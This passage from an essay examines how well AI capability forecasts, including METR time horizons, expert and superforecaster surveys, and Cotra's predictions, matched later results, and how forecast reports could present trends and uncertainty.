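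The third scenario, "Progress continues", now looks cautious on this measure. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, or two doublings from 40 hours. The best models would reach 160 hours in August 2027 if the doubling time is 131 days, and in January 2028 if it is seven months. Taking until 2030 would be a slowdown. The comparison is rough, because the OECD had in mind many kinds of professional work, including dealing with other people, while METR mostly tests software tasks at a 50% success rate.

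Scenarios also need replacing. Britain's Government Office for Science published a set in 2023, and its *AI Scenarios 2030* updated them because capabilities had "advanced dramatically". The update includes a warning that the scenarios are not predictions.

### Forecasters lag too

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked its forecasters' predictions against events several times. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI's scores on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters underestimated them most.

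The same thing happened with more recent questions. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier leading models had each solved one, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast was still too low, but the small test set makes the jump look larger than it was.

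The next miss came while the survey was still open. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

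The experts' figure implies a doubling time of 216 days, almost exactly the old seven-month trend. Extending the 131-day trend from the same starting point gives 5.8 hours. Todd, a panel member, had forecast six hours and in October thought that was on track. For a measure with a good recent trend, printing that trend would probably have served a report's readers better than printing the experts' median.

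Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026 is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but nobody planning around that forecast would have been ready so soon.

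Other forecasts were too high. Fifteen forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of about 66%, well above the actual 40%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, while the actual result was 81%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged the combined forecasts for 2025 about right on benchmarks overall. So a committee can't correct expert forecasts by raising them all by a fixed amount.

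### Cotra's forecast and its revision

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up, as she explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 37 days after the forecast. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

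So far the correction looks like a bigger mistake than the original forecast. In November the best models reached about 40 hours, which was 1.7 times her first median, while her new median was at least 2.5 times higher than what they reached. METR has changed its tasks since, and December could bring another jump, so this comparison isn't final. But her original 80th percentile of about 40 hours was almost exactly right, and an official who had planned for that figure would not have needed to revise the plan.

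### When a trend breaks or a test runs out

Todd thinks many of his early forecasts were too low because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends, and growth then stayed on the fast one. Such a compromise is reasonable under uncertainty, but it gives a figure that fits neither trend.

It can take a long time to find out which trend is right. Horizons that double every 131 days and every 213 days differ by a factor of

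2^(t/131 − t/213)

after t days. It takes about 13 months for the factor to reach 2.3, which is how far METR's horizons could be off because of errors in its human timings. A single new result therefore can't settle the question, though a series of results can do so sooner. Authors could say in advance what would change their minds, for example that growth has probably slowed if no model beats a stated horizon by a stated date.

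A projection also stops being useful once models can solve nearly every problem on the test. Todd gives a FrontierMath score of 94% for September 2026, which leaves almost nothing to forecast. Epoch AI has since released a harder test. Burnham, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, describes 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A new test has no past scores from which to project a trend. Its makers could supply a short history by running several older models on it, but those models may all score zero on very hard problems.

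Time horizons may become unreliable in a different way. Cotra argues that a team can often divide a month-long software project into shorter tasks. If AI agents can do the same, a system that reliably does 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, and its measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. A report that gives a doubling time should therefore also state the length of the longest task in the test and caution against projecting far beyond it.

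### What these devices cost

A forecast can look more certain than it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's June summary says that the median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. It defines AGI as AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The forecast assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Together, the two figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally misreported some predictions of how the panel would vote as probabilities, and the Institute corrected them after readers objected.

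A median also hides disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A report can show this spread by adding one line beside the median. Surveying the same experts each year would also show whether they revise their forecasts too slowly, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that the choice of experts and the framing of questions still distort survey results.

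Relying on one measure is risky. If governments made METR's time horizon the official measure of AI, developers would have a strong reason to train for it. Some of the forecasters who overestimated SWE-bench scores had expected developers to train for that test, because companies feature it in their announcements and, according to Epoch AI, assign staff to raise their scores. A committee could print trends for two or three tests from different fields. If the trends differed, readers would learn that progress is uneven, though the summary would be harder to quote.

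Officials may also treat a forecast date as certain. "75% by 2030" sounds like four years to prepare, although the experts meant an even chance that it would happen sooner. For a danger that needs preparation, authors could first give the date by which forecasters see a 20% chance, then the median. A ministry that prepared for the earlier date would sometimes spend money too soon. Authors would have to explain each time why they put that date first, or critics would count every uneventful year as a failed prediction.
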